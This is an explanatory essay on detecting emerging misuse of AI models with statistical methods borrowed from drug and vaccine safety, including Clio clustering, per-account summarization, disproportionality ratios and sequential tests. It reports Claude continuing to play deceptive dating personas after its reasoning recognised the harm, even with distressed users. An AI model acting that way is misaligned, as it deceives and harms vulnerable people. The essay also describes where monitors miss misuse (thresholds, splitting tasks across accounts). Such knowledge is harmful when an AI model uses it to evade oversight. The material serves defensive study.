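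Sampling makes the delay longer. Suppose each account has one such conversation a month and the run samples a tenth of all conversations. The chance that the sample misses all six is 0.9^6, or 53%. There would have to be about 250 accounts before 25 could be expected in the sample, which takes six months of doubling. A spammer with 5,000 accounts passes the threshold on the first day. The rule therefore detects large automated operations sooner than the few unconnected people who matter more for early warning.

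Anthropic handles the conflict by running Clio with the thresholds for research and without them for safety work. The safety runs also skip the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace clusters back to accounts. They review suspicious clusters by hand, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone. This seems a reasonable compromise, but users have to trust the staff with access rather than rely on the output being anonymous.

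Even without a threshold, Clio can miss the six conversations. K-means tends to put its centres where there are many conversations, so a tiny group often ends up inside a larger one. If a cluster of 100 contains all six, the model that writes the description gets 50 summaries, including about three of the six on average. It is instructed to describe what most of the summaries have in common, so it will probably leave those three out. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. They keep k secret because knowing it would help misusers work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

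Privacy concerns are raising the research thresholds. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) questions whether the layered protections in such systems guarantee users' privacy. Anthropic's outside auditors failed to identify any user in the pilot data, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies.

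A formal privacy guarantee could make small groups even harder to see. Differential privacy, the best-known kind, lets one person's data change the chance of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For six people the limit is e^(6ε), or about 1.8 at a strict setting of ε = 0.1. A warning that would appear 1% of the time without the six blackmailers could then appear at most 1.8% of the time with them. At ε = 1 the limit is about 400, which leaves room for detection but protects each person much less.

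Outside researchers are therefore unlikely to spot emerging misuse in this kind of data while the misuse is still rare. Without releasing any descriptions of the clusters, a provider could at least tell them how many clusters it dropped from a run for being too small, and how many of those a model had rated as highly concerning.

### Summarising one account at a time

Another approach avoids the threshold by looking for patterns within a single account. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how Anthropic monitors sessions in which Claude operates a computer. A click on a website may be part of a software test or one of thousands of fake clicks on an advertisement, and a classifier that scores each interaction separately can't tell which.

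Anthropic's system first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (roughly, word fragments), recording what the user seemed to want and what happened. The original interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include screenshots. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm, and cites the interactions that support its conclusion. A human reviewer who thinks the report indicates a violation reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because the cited interactions alone would tend to confirm the model's conclusion.

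The model works from a list of known harms, but it also has instructions to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't specifically cover. This is the nearest published example of a monitor finding something its builders hadn't named. Anyone who saw those attempts would recognise the danger, though, and a harm that looks innocent even in summary would be harder to catch.

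Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole accounts "highly reliable" but give no figure, and acknowledge that the quality of these reports is harder to measure. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they had found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

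This method needs only one account to work, so each of the six blackmailers would get a report. But it can miss work that someone spreads across accounts. In 2026 Anthropic described an Iranian actor who used free accounts in 16 separate organisations and split a phishing project into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent against the separate tasks. A report on any one of those accounts might have described only ordinary web development. Clio compares accounts with each other, so each system catches some misuse that the other misses.

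### The dating apps

The China-based studio that ran more than 4,700 invented dating personas in April 2026 would have been difficult to catch with either method. Users paid to keep chatting, and about three in four of the profiles they swiped through were AI personas. The rest were real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that anyone who doubted the app could meet a human.

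The studio had told the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. But a legitimate role-play app may also tell a model to stay in character, so no single exchange revealed the deception. The difference is whether the customer knows the persona is automated. That depends on how the studio advertised the app, which the conversation doesn't show.

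Clio could probably have grouped the personas, since they shared a purpose and a set of instructions, much like the role-play accounts it found in 2024. A summary of the whole operation would also have shown its size. Either the cluster or the summary could have given an investigator a reason to look up the apps and read their advertising, but honest companion apps would have produced similar clusters and summaries.

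In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning before a reply showed that it had recognised the harm, but it then carried on in character. In some of these exchanges, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Providers could search for such reasoning as a sign of misuse. Even if it appeared in only one message in 10,000, the studio's 2.36 million messages would have contained about 236 examples. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the network, so it isn't clear whether this reasoning helped to find it or turned up later.

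### Estimating what is still unseen

A provider that uses all these methods still doesn't know how much it is missing. The Good-Turing formula gives a partial answer. Suppose analysts sort 5,000 flagged conversations by the pattern of misuse they contain, and 40 patterns appear exactly once. The chance that the next flagged conversation will contain a new pattern is then about 40/5,000, or 0.8%.

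To see why, suppose that one of the 5,000 conversations, picked at random, had arrived last. Its pattern would be new only if it were one of the 40 that appear once, so the chance is 40 in 5,000. More generally, if a pattern makes up a share p of flagged conversations, the chance of seeing it exactly once among n is np(1 − p)^(n−1). The chance of missing it n times and then seeing it next is p(1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly the first chance divided by n. Summed over all patterns, the chance that the next conversation shows a new pattern is therefore approximately the expected number of patterns that appear once, divided by n.

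About 8 of the next 1,000 flagged conversations should therefore show a pattern that the analysts haven't seen before. Chance could easily have made the count of 40 about 13 higher or lower, so the true rate could be from about 5 to 11 per 1,000, or somewhat outside that range.

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent draws from a mix that isn't changing. Misuse breaks both assumptions. Misusers change their methods when a provider blocks them, which can make the estimate too low. One operator may also send hundreds of near-identical conversations, which increases n without adding much information. Counting actors instead of conversations helps with this repetition. If the 5,000 conversations came from 1,000 actors, and 60 patterns were each used by only one actor, the chance that the next actor uses a pattern not yet seen is about 6%.

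The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts divide the patterns. If 20 of the 40 were familiar schemes under new names, the estimate would fall to 0.4%. It covers only flagged conversations, so it leaves out any kind of misuse that no detector catches. To include such misuse, a provider would have to sort a random sample of unflagged conversations in the same way, and most of the patterns that appeared once would be odd but harmless.

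## Testing whether a pattern is more common than expected

Once analysts have named a pattern of misuse, they can count it, but the count alone doesn't tell them whether the pattern is unusual. Suppose a provider launches a feature that lets its model fill in forms on websites. In the first month it flags 400 accounts that use the feature, and reviewers find that 8 of them are applying for jobs under invented identities. The provider also flags 19,600 accounts that don't use the feature, and 40 of those are committing the same fraud. (The numbers are invented.)

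Drug regulators have a similar problem when eight reports link a medicine to liver failure. They often don't know how many people take the medicine, so they look for disproportionality, meaning that a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about other products.

### Two ratios from one table

The calculation starts from a table with two rows and two columns.

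| Flagged accounts | Job fraud | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the feature | a = 8 | b = 392 | 400 |
| Don't use it | c = 40 | d = 19,560 | 19,600 |
| Total | 48 | 19,952 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of job fraud in the first row by the share in the second:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 2% / 0.204% = 9.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

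ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (8/392) / (40/19,560) = 10.0

A value of 1 for either ratio means that job fraud makes up the same share of the feature's flagged accounts as of the others. The two ratios are almost equal here because job fraud is rare in both rows. They differ more when a pattern is common. If job fraud made up 50% of the feature's row and 20% of the other, the PRR would be 2.5 and the ROR would be 4.

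A high ratio can still be a coincidence. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, therefore required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from the one we would expect if the feature and the fraud were unrelated. In a large table, chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time. The job-fraud table easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 46 after Yates's correction, a standard adjustment for small counts. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when the expected count is this low, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion. If chance would produce 0.96 cases on average, it would produce eight or more about once in 130,000 tries.

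Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK. From 1996 to 1998, 481 drug-reaction pairs met these criteria. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably effects of the disease being treated, and 17%, or about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation. The 70% is reassuring because it means the method mostly picks out real reactions, but it also means that most of what the method finds is already known. An AI provider would need to filter out combinations it already understands before asking anyone to read the rest.

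Many analysts now use a confidence interval instead of chi-squared. The 95% interval for the job-fraud PRR runs from 4.6 to 20.8, using the formula in *Disproportionality Functions for Pharmacovigilance* (Gauffin, 2025), the manual for a free software package. A common rule requires at least three cases and a lower bound above 1. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) reports that a threshold on the lower bound worked better alone than combined with a minimum ratio. That makes sense, because a minimum PRR of 2 would exclude a harm with a PRR of 1.5 even if there were thousands of reports.

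These tests assume that the analysts chose the pattern before they looked at the counts. If they noticed job fraud only because they were reading those eight accounts, they should test it on accounts flagged afterwards. Repeating the test every month also makes it more likely that a pattern will cross the threshold by chance.

### One case against 0.02 expected

Most combinations of a feature and a pattern have far fewer than eight cases. Suppose one account uses the feature to forge prescriptions, and chance would produce 0.02 such cases. The observed count is 50 times the expected count, which looks much more alarming than job fraud but is based on one account. If a provider compared 50 features with 200 patterns, and chance would produce 0.02 cases in each of the 10,000 combinations, about 200 combinations would contain at least one case by coincidence. Each of those would have a ratio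 of 50 or more, so an analyst who sorted the list by ratio would have to read about 200 coincidences before reaching the job fraud.

Shrinkage deals with this by pulling estimates based on few cases towards "no effect". The information component (IC) does so by adding 0.5 to both the observed count O and the expected count E:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

For job fraud, E is 400 × 48 / 20,000 = 0.96, the number we would see if job fraud were as common among the feature's accounts as among all 20,000. (The PRR leaves the feature's own accounts out of the comparison, which would give 0.82.) The IC is log₂(8.5/1.46) = 2.5. An IC of zero means the observed and expected counts match, and each extra point doubles the ratio between them, so 2.5 corresponds to a ratio of 5.8. Shrinkage has reduced the ratio by about a third, from 8.3. For the forged prescription, the IC is log₂(1.5/0.52) = 1.5,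 and shrinkage reduces the ratio from 50 to 2.9.

The lower bound separates the two cases even more clearly. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives a convenient approximation:

lower bound = IC − 3.3/(O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2/(O + 0.5)^1.5

This gives a lower bound of about 1.3 for job fraud (the exact calculation gives 1.4), so the fraud is probably at least 2.5 times as common as expected. For the forged prescription, the lower bound is −2.3, so the true ratio could easily be below 1. Analysts usually investigate only if the lower bound is above zero.

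In Bayesian terms, the 0.5 means that before seeing any data, the analyst assumes the true ratio is probably around 1, and gives this assumption the weight of half a case observed where half a case was expected. Eight real cases easily outweigh it, but one does not. pvda's *Disproportionality analysis*, the guide to the same software, notes that the 0.5 acts as a built-in "rule of 3". With one or two cases, the lower bound stays below zero however small the expected count is. Three cases raise it above zero only if the expected count is below about 0.34.

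### Letting the data choose the shrinkage

The value 0.5 is arbitrary, and estimates should arguably be shrunk less in a database where strong associations are common. In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), the statistician William DuMouchel used the data to estimate how much to shrink, an approach called empirical Bayes. He used an FDA table of 1,398 drugs and 952 adverse events. It had about 1.3 million cells and an average count of 3.7, but most cells contained 0 or 1.

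The method assumes that each count varies randomly around λE, where λ is the true ratio for that drug-event pair. It then uses all the pairs together to estimate how λ varies across the database. DuMouchel described this variation with a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves for positive numbers. One curve can fit the many unremarkable pairs while the other fits the few strong ones.

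Suppose a provider fitted such a model and found that 95% of its pairs had true ratios close to 1, while the other 5%, the strong group, had ratios spread widely around an average of 5. (The curves have shape 10 and rate 10, and shape 1 and rate 0.2, respectively.) Before looking at its count, we would give the job-fraud pair a 5% chance of belonging to the strong group. An unremarkable pair would almost never produce eight cases when only 0.96 were expected, so the chance rises to 98% and the estimated ratio is about 7. The forged-prescription pair's one case is also surprising when only 0.02 were expected, but there are so many unremarkable pairs that some will produce such a count. Its chance of belonging to the strong group therefore rises only to 18%, and its estimated ratio is about 1.5.

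The FDA uses a version of this method, the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker, to routinely screen drug reports. Its estimate is the geometric mean of the likely ratios, and analysts often investigate when the lower end of the 90% interval is at least 2. In the agency's data, shrinkage reduced a ratio of 10,000 that was based on one case to nearly 1. With 20 cases, a raw ratio of 10 could be enough for a strong signal.

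A provider with a few dozen features may have too few pairs to estimate the curves reliably. The IC is easier to calculate and explain, and the choice of method probably matters less than having good case definitions. All these methods assume that cases are independent, so if one person owns all eight job-fraud accounts, they should count as one case.

### What can hide a pattern or create a false one

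A disproportionality measure compares shares, so a change in one pattern affects the measure for all the others. Suppose a spam campaign reaches the new feature and the provider flags another 3,600 accounts there. The same eight accounts are still committing job fraud, but they now make up 0.2% of the feature's 4,000 flagged accounts instead of 2%. The PRR falls from 9.8 to 0.98 and the signal disappears.

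This is masking, in which a heavily reported pattern hides others. Masking can also come from the comparison group. If a gang opened 400 job-fraud accounts that didn't use the feature, job fraud would rise to 2.2% of the other flagged accounts, and the PRR for the feature would fall to 0.9. The obvious remedy is to remove the dominant pattern and recalculate. Counting actors instead of accounts also helps, since one actor might own all 3,600 spam accounts.

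Confounding works the other way and can create a signal that has little to do with the feature. Suppose job seekers like the new feature because job applications involve a lot of forms. Of the feature's 400 flagged accounts, 300 are working on job applications, compared with 1,500 of the 19,600 others. If all the fraud occurs in these accounts, it makes up 8/300 of them for the feature and 40/1,500 for the rest. Both are 2.7%, so the PRR among people working on job applications is 1. The signal arises because the feature attracts job seekers, some of whom are fraudsters. Similarly, in drug safety, Evans and colleagues attributed 13% of signals to the patients' underlying disease.

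A provider that learned this would have no reason to redesign the feature. It might still want to investigate the fraud, because a confounded signal can help uncover real misuse even when the feature does not encourage that misuse.

EMA's guideline recommends considering separate calculations for subgroups of patients. Separate calculations consistently worked better than stratification, which combines the subgroup results into one adjusted figure. According to EMA's *Good Signal Detection Practices* (2016), dividing reports by age, country and continent improved precision the most. AI providers could try dividing theirs by country, type of customer, and whether people use the model in a chat window or through another company's software. But subgroups need a lot of data. If the eight job-fraud accounts were spread evenly over four regions, each would have two, which is below the three-case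 minimum.

### Counting users instead of flags

Because a provider can usually measure exposure, it can also compare the observed number of cases with an expected number based on actual use.

Suppose the provider has 10 million accounts and 100,000 of them use the new feature. It found 40 job-fraud accounts among the other 9.9 million, or about 4 per million. At that rate, we would expect 0.4 cases among the feature's users. The provider found 8, which is 20 times as many.

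Now suppose 2 million accounts use the feature. The other 8 million contain 40 job-fraud accounts, or 5 per million, so we would expect 10 cases among the feature's users. The provider found 8, so job fraud is no more common among them than elsewhere, even though the table of flagged accounts hasn't changed and the PRR is still 9.8.

The PRR is high in this version because the feature's users are rarely flagged for anything, so job fraud makes up a large share of their few flags. The provider flagged 200 of them per million, compared with 2,450 per million other accounts. The PRR equals the relative rate of the pattern divided by the relative rate of flags of all kinds, which is 0.8/0.082 here. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) warn against treating the PRR as a measure of risk,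 a mistake they find in many published studies.

Using exposure as the denominator also removes the masking. A spam campaign doesn't change the number of job-fraud accounts per million users, unless the spammers' accounts noticeably increase the user count.

One advantage of disproportionality for a provider is that it can cancel out differences in detection. Suppose the provider's classifier has trouble reading web forms and misses half of all misuse in the new feature. With perfect detection, it would have flagged 800 accounts there, including 16 for job fraud. The missed cases halve the rate per user, but the PRR is 9.8 either way because the number of job-fraud accounts and the total both fall by half. It therefore makes sense to calculate both measures and, if they disagree, to find out why.

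Experience in drug safety is a reason not to expect too much from exposure data. Researchers can count both patients and illnesses in electronic health records, yet *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* reports that only 2.9% of more than 2,400 drug signals from 1986 to 2019 were based on epidemiological data. Most of those studies followed up suspicions that had arisen elsewhere. In one pilot, researchers reviewed about 500 statistical signals from British primary care records and closed more than 400 at the first check. One likely reason is that health records list every illness, whereas people send spontaneous reports because they suspect the drug. An AI provider's flags fall somewhere between these two kinds of data.

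### RotaShield: fewer reports than chance predicted

Observed and expected counts are comparable only if they are equally complete. In 1999, the counts for a harmful vaccine were not, which could have made it appear safe.

The United States licensed the RotaShield vaccine in August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe gastroenteritis. By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's notice *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared the reports with the number expected by chance.

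Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by 1 June. Counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years. Before the vaccine, infants in New York were hospitalized with intussusception at a rate of 51 per 100,000 infant-years, so about 15 cases would be expected in those weeks by coincidence (the CDC gave a range of 14 to 16). The reports included 11 infants vaccinated before 1 June who became ill within a week of a dose. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the condition was slightly less common than usual after vaccination.

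The CDC was still alarmed, because its expected count came from hospital records, which include most cases, while its observed count came from voluntary reports. If people had reported fewer than about three quarters of the cases, the true number was already higher than expected.

There were other reasons for concern. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the condition, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Twelve of the 15 reported infants became ill between three and seven days after a dose, whereas coincidences should be spread over a longer period. (Doctors are more likely to report an illness that soon follows a vaccination, so this was suggestive rather than conclusive.)

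*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) describes an investigation that began on 27 May 1999, after nine reports of intussusception. Preliminary results from one Californian health system, which had records of which infants were vaccinated, put the risk in the week after a dose at 5.7 times the usual level, but there were so few cases that the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota gave a similar rate. Neither result was conclusive, but the CDC was worried that both agreed with the original reports, and it recommended postponing vaccination until November. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, RotaShield, in October.

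CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Infants in the Californian study had received an average of 1.7 doses. If that was typical, the 1.5 million doses went to about 900,000 infants and caused roughly 90 to 180 extra cases, many times the 15 reported.

A provider could make the same mistake if it calculated the expected count from a thorough manual audit and the observed count from an ordinary classifier. Using the same classifier for both would be better, because if it misses half the cases everywhere, both counts are halved and their ratio stays the same. Even then, the comparison may fail for emerging misuse, because a new variant is often harder to detect than the older kind used to calculate the expected count. An observed count that matches the expected one is therefore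 weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### How many known harms the measures find, and how early

The usual test checks when a statistical rule would have flagged harms that regulators eventually recognised. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), a study led by Yolanda Alvarez, applied this test to 191 products, using a rule that required three reports and a PRR with a lower bound above 1. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the products' official information.

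| Result of the statistical rule | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before other methods found the reaction | 217 | 53.6% |
| Flagged afterwards | 79 | about 19.5% |
| Not flagged during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

The rule flagged 217 reactions first, by an average of 2.45 years. That average leaves out the reactions it flagged late or never, so it isn't the time a regulator would save on a typical harm. The regulator would also save that time only if somebody recognised the signal as real when it appeared. The rule produced 1,561 signals that needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for every reaction it caught early. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a serious harm, but the study concluded that regulators should use statistics only alongside their other methods.

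The FDA has found similar lead times in hindsight. Data mining could have detected fractures in the wires of an implanted defibrillator, the Sprint Fidelis, in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods did. Data mining has also succeeded in real time at least once. The gamma Poisson shrinker alone detected seizures with fever in young children after the 2010–11 Fluzone flu vaccine. This was the first vaccine signal found that way.

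The choice of measure matters little. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, tested 15 rules based on five measures, using 220 products and seven databases. Performance depended strongly on the thresholds, but every measure could achieve about the same results with suitable ones. They therefore recommend choosing a measure that is easy to run and interpret. *An evaluation of statistical approaches to postmarketing surveillance* used simulations, and a likelihood ratio test did best in almost every one. But simulated reports lack many of the biases in real ones, so the comparison on real databases is probably the better guide.

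EMA's guideline advises reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio. In the European database, raising the minimum from three reports to five removed a quarter of the false positives but also lost 12% of the true signals that the rule would have caught early. In monitoring for emerging misuse, that tradeoff would usually be reasonable for spam but not for severe harms.

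Candore and colleagues also found that precision, the share of signals that prove real, falls over a product's life. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this partly to the growing number and variety of reports, which make real signals harder to distinguish. A provider should therefore probably look most closely at new models and features, where it also has the least experience of normal use.

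None of these figures transfers directly to AI, where cases can arrive within hours rather than gradually through doctors' reports. More importantly, the reference lists contain only harms that somebody eventually recognised. If a rule flags a real harm that nobody confirms, the test counts it as a false alarm. This problem is likely to be worse for misuse, because misusers try to avoid detection.

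EMA's guideline tells organisations to measure performance on their own database. AI providers could do the same by replaying the logs from the months before past investigations. For each rule, they could record when it would have flagged the misuse under investigation and how many other patterns it would have flagged by then. They would need to use the classifiers that were running at the time, because a classifier trained on the finished investigation would find the misuse too easily.

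Candore and colleagues suspected that substantial improvement would require new methods. One candidate is vigiRank, which the WHO programme's centre in Uppsala developed for its own database. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) explain in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* that it combines disproportionality with how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from and whether they include a written account. In an earlier retrospective test, it appeared to perform better than disproportionality alone. A provider could build a similar score from the number of unconnected actors, how recently they started and how much of their activity it can see. This score would rank eight job-fraud accounts with different owners well above eight that share a payment card, even though both groups have the same PRR.

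## Watching counts over time

A table of flagged accounts compares counts at one point in time. For early warning, a provider has to repeat the comparison as new cases arrive, and each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose nothing is wrong, and an analyst tests each week's new cases separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Testing the running total each week lowers that chance, because each total includes all the earlier cases and the results tend to agree. But about fifty tests of a running total still raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to roughly one in three, and an analyst who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get one.

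Sequential tests solve this problem because an analyst can repeat them as data arrive without raising the chance of a false alarm.

### Wald's test and the MaxSPRT

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. After each new case, the analyst calculates how much more probable the data would be if a particular harm existed than if it didn't. If this likelihood ratio rises above an upper limit, the analyst raises an alarm. If it falls below a lower limit, they stop and conclude that the harm is absent, and otherwise they keep watching.

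When there is no harm, an alarm set at a likelihood ratio of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being triggered, whether the analyst looks once or every day. This is because the ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. However long they play, the chance that they ever hold £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, they could make an average profit by stopping at £20, which is impossible in fair games.

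Suppose chance alone would produce μ cases and the harm multiplies the rate by R. After c cases, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is c ln R − (R − 1)μ. The analyst has to choose R in advance, and Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, warn that the test is very sensitive to this choice. If six cases occur where two were expected, an analyst looking for a doubling gets 2.2, which is fairly strong evidence of harm. An analyst looking for a tenfold rise gets −4.2, because such a rise should have produced about 20 cases. The second analyst could stop and report no problem even though the rate seems to have tripled.

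Vaccine researchers therefore use a variant called the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It uses whichever R fits the data best, which is c/μ. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is then

LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

or zero if there are no more cases than expected. With two expected, six cases give 2.6 and seven give 3.8. If surveillance will end when the expected count reaches ten, the critical value is 3.47, so the seventh case triggers the alarm. The gambler's limit would have been ln 20, or 3.0. The MaxSPRT needs a higher one because it chooses R after seeing the data. The critical value also rises with the length of surveillance, to 3.95 for 100 expected cases.

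With these settings, a single case can trigger an alarm if it arrives before the expected count reaches about 0.012. Analysts usually don't want that, and R Documentation's *Critical values for group and continuous sequential analysis with Poisson data* suggests requiring at least four cases. A minimum can also speed up detection. If the rate has doubled and surveillance runs to 20 expected cases, requiring three cases raises the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average wait from 6.96 expected cases to 6.62. This happens because lone early cases can no longer cause false alarms, so the test can use a lower critical value for everything else and still keep the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%.

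Kulldorff and Silva measure waiting time in expected cases, because the wait in calendar time depends on how many people use the product. These are their results for a minimum of three cases.

| True rate compared with expected | Chance of an alarm by 10 expected cases | Average wait | Chance of an alarm by 100 expected cases | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 32% | 4.3 | 98% | 28.5 |
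| 2 times | 73% | 4.1 | over 99.9% | 8.9 |
| 3 times | 99% | 2.3 | over 99.9% | 2.8 |
| 4 times | over 99.9% | 1.3 | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

(The average waits include only the occasions on which the test raised an alarm.)

Suppose a provider normally expects one case a month of some kind of misuse, and plans to continue surveillance until the expected total reaches 100 cases. A fourfold rise would take about six weeks to detect. A 50% rise would take more than two years, by which time the provider would probably have replaced the model.

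Like the tests on a single table, these figures assume that cases are independent, so it again makes sense to count actors.

### CUSUM charts and scan statistics

The MaxSPRT counts all cases since surveillance began, which suits a product launch but makes it slow to detect a later change. Suppose a provider expects two cases a week and sees exactly two a week for 50 weeks, then the rate doubles. The 100 earlier cases dilute the new ones, and a test designed for 150 expected cases would take about 18 more weeks to raise an alarm.

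A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories use for quality control, avoids this. Each week the analyst adds the new cases to a running score and subtracts a fixed allowance, set between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting. If the score would fall below zero, the analyst sets it to zero, so quiet periods don't offset later increases. With an allowance of three, weekly counts of 2, 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 6 give scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 6. An alarm set at six goes off in the seventh week. With these settings, a doubled rate takes about six weeks to detect on average, and the normal rate produces a false alarm about once in eight years.

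A CUSUM chart keeps producing false alarms for as long as it runs, whereas the MaxSPRT limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% over the whole period. A provider probably needs the MaxSPRT for the months after a launch and CUSUM charts for older products, where misusers may discover a new trick at any time.

Both methods monitor a single count. A tree-based scan statistic tests narrow and broad categories together, so a provider with hundreds of categories of misuse doesn't have to decide beforehand how broad a category to test. The analyst arranges the categories in a hierarchy, as MedDRA does for drug reactions, and calculates the LLR for every branch at every level. Suppose four narrow kinds of invoice fraud each have two cases where 0.5 were expected. Each has an LLR of only 1.3, but the branch that contains all four has eight cases where two were expected, and its LLR is 5.1.

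To correct for searching so many branches, the analyst simulates thousands of datasets in which nothing is wrong and records the highest LLR in each. A branch in the real data counts as a signal only if its LLR exceeds 95% of those maximums. When two cases are expected, chance produces eight or more about once in 900 tries. That would be convincing in a tree with 20 branches, but among 1,000 similar branches, about one would be expected to reach that count by chance. The method can't find a pattern that spans separate branches, such as one gang combining invoice fraud with malware.

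### A vaccine that doubled the risk of seizures

In 2005 the FDA licensed MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). Until then, toddlers had received the MMR vaccine and a separate varicella vaccine. Trials had found more fevers after the combined injection, but nobody knew whether it also caused more febrile seizures, convulsions that fever can trigger in young children.

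The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US government-sponsored system, holds vaccination and medical records from eight healthcare organisations with more than 9 million members. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* describes how researchers used the Datalink from 2007 to monitor six conditions in vaccinated children aged 12 to 23 months. Every week they counted the children who had gone to hospital with a seizure within 42 days of an MMRV injection. They used the MaxSPRT to compare the total with the number expected from seizure rates after MMR between 2000 and 2006.

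The test raised an alarm after 43,353 doses, which children had received over about 18 months. The researchers then used a temporal scan statistic, which checks every time window of up to 21 days and corrects for testing so many windows. Seizures clustered between about 7 and 10 days after vaccination. The study's final rates imply that the first 43,000 children had about 40 seizures in those four days, compared with about 20 if they had received separate injections.

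In February 2008 the researchers reported their finding to the committee that advises the US government on vaccines, and the committee dropped its stated preference for MMRV. The researchers kept counting until their data covered 83,107 children who had received MMRV and 376,354 who had received separate injections on the same day. The risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 times as high with MMRV as with separate injections (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra febrile seizure per 2,300 doses. The researchers also read the medical records of 451 children who had seizures after either vaccination and confirmed that 87% of the seizures were febrile. As far as they knew, this was the first confirmed harm that a real-time vaccine monitoring system had detected.

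How soon an alarm comes depends partly on the method. *Connecting the data to the science* (Nelson, 2016) describes two later analyses that compared children vaccinated over the same period. One measured extra seizures per dose instead of a ratio and would have raised an alarm after 17,321 doses. The other used a form of regression and would have raised one after 48,233. Both used different data than the original monitoring did, so it's hard to say how much of their difference from the original result comes from the method.

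Nelson credits the success largely to a question that was easy to study. The children were healthy, their records showed exactly when they were vaccinated, and a seizure is sudden and alarming enough that parents take the child to hospital. Some kinds of misuse, such as an attempt to upload a known child abuse image, are nearly as easy to count. A slow change in how fraudsters use a model is much harder to count, because it is uncertain when the change began and what counts as a case.

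### Rofecoxib and the problem of common harms

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Would a sequential test have detected the problem sooner?

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), by Brown and colleagues, replayed insurance claims from nine US health plans as if they were arriving live. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the claims covered about eight million people over six years. Brown and colleagues applied the MaxSPRT to five known pairs of a drug and a harm, including rofecoxib and heart attacks, and to two pairs with no known link. It detected four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and raised no alarm for the other two pairs. The number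 of cases it needed to detect a harm varied substantially. A separate analysis of rofecoxib, using the same health plans but a different sequential method, gave results consistent with theirs.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that British records could have revealed the danger within two years of the launch. But in both studies the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to examine. In 1999, heart attacks after rofecoxib would have been one of thousands of combinations of drug and illness to check.

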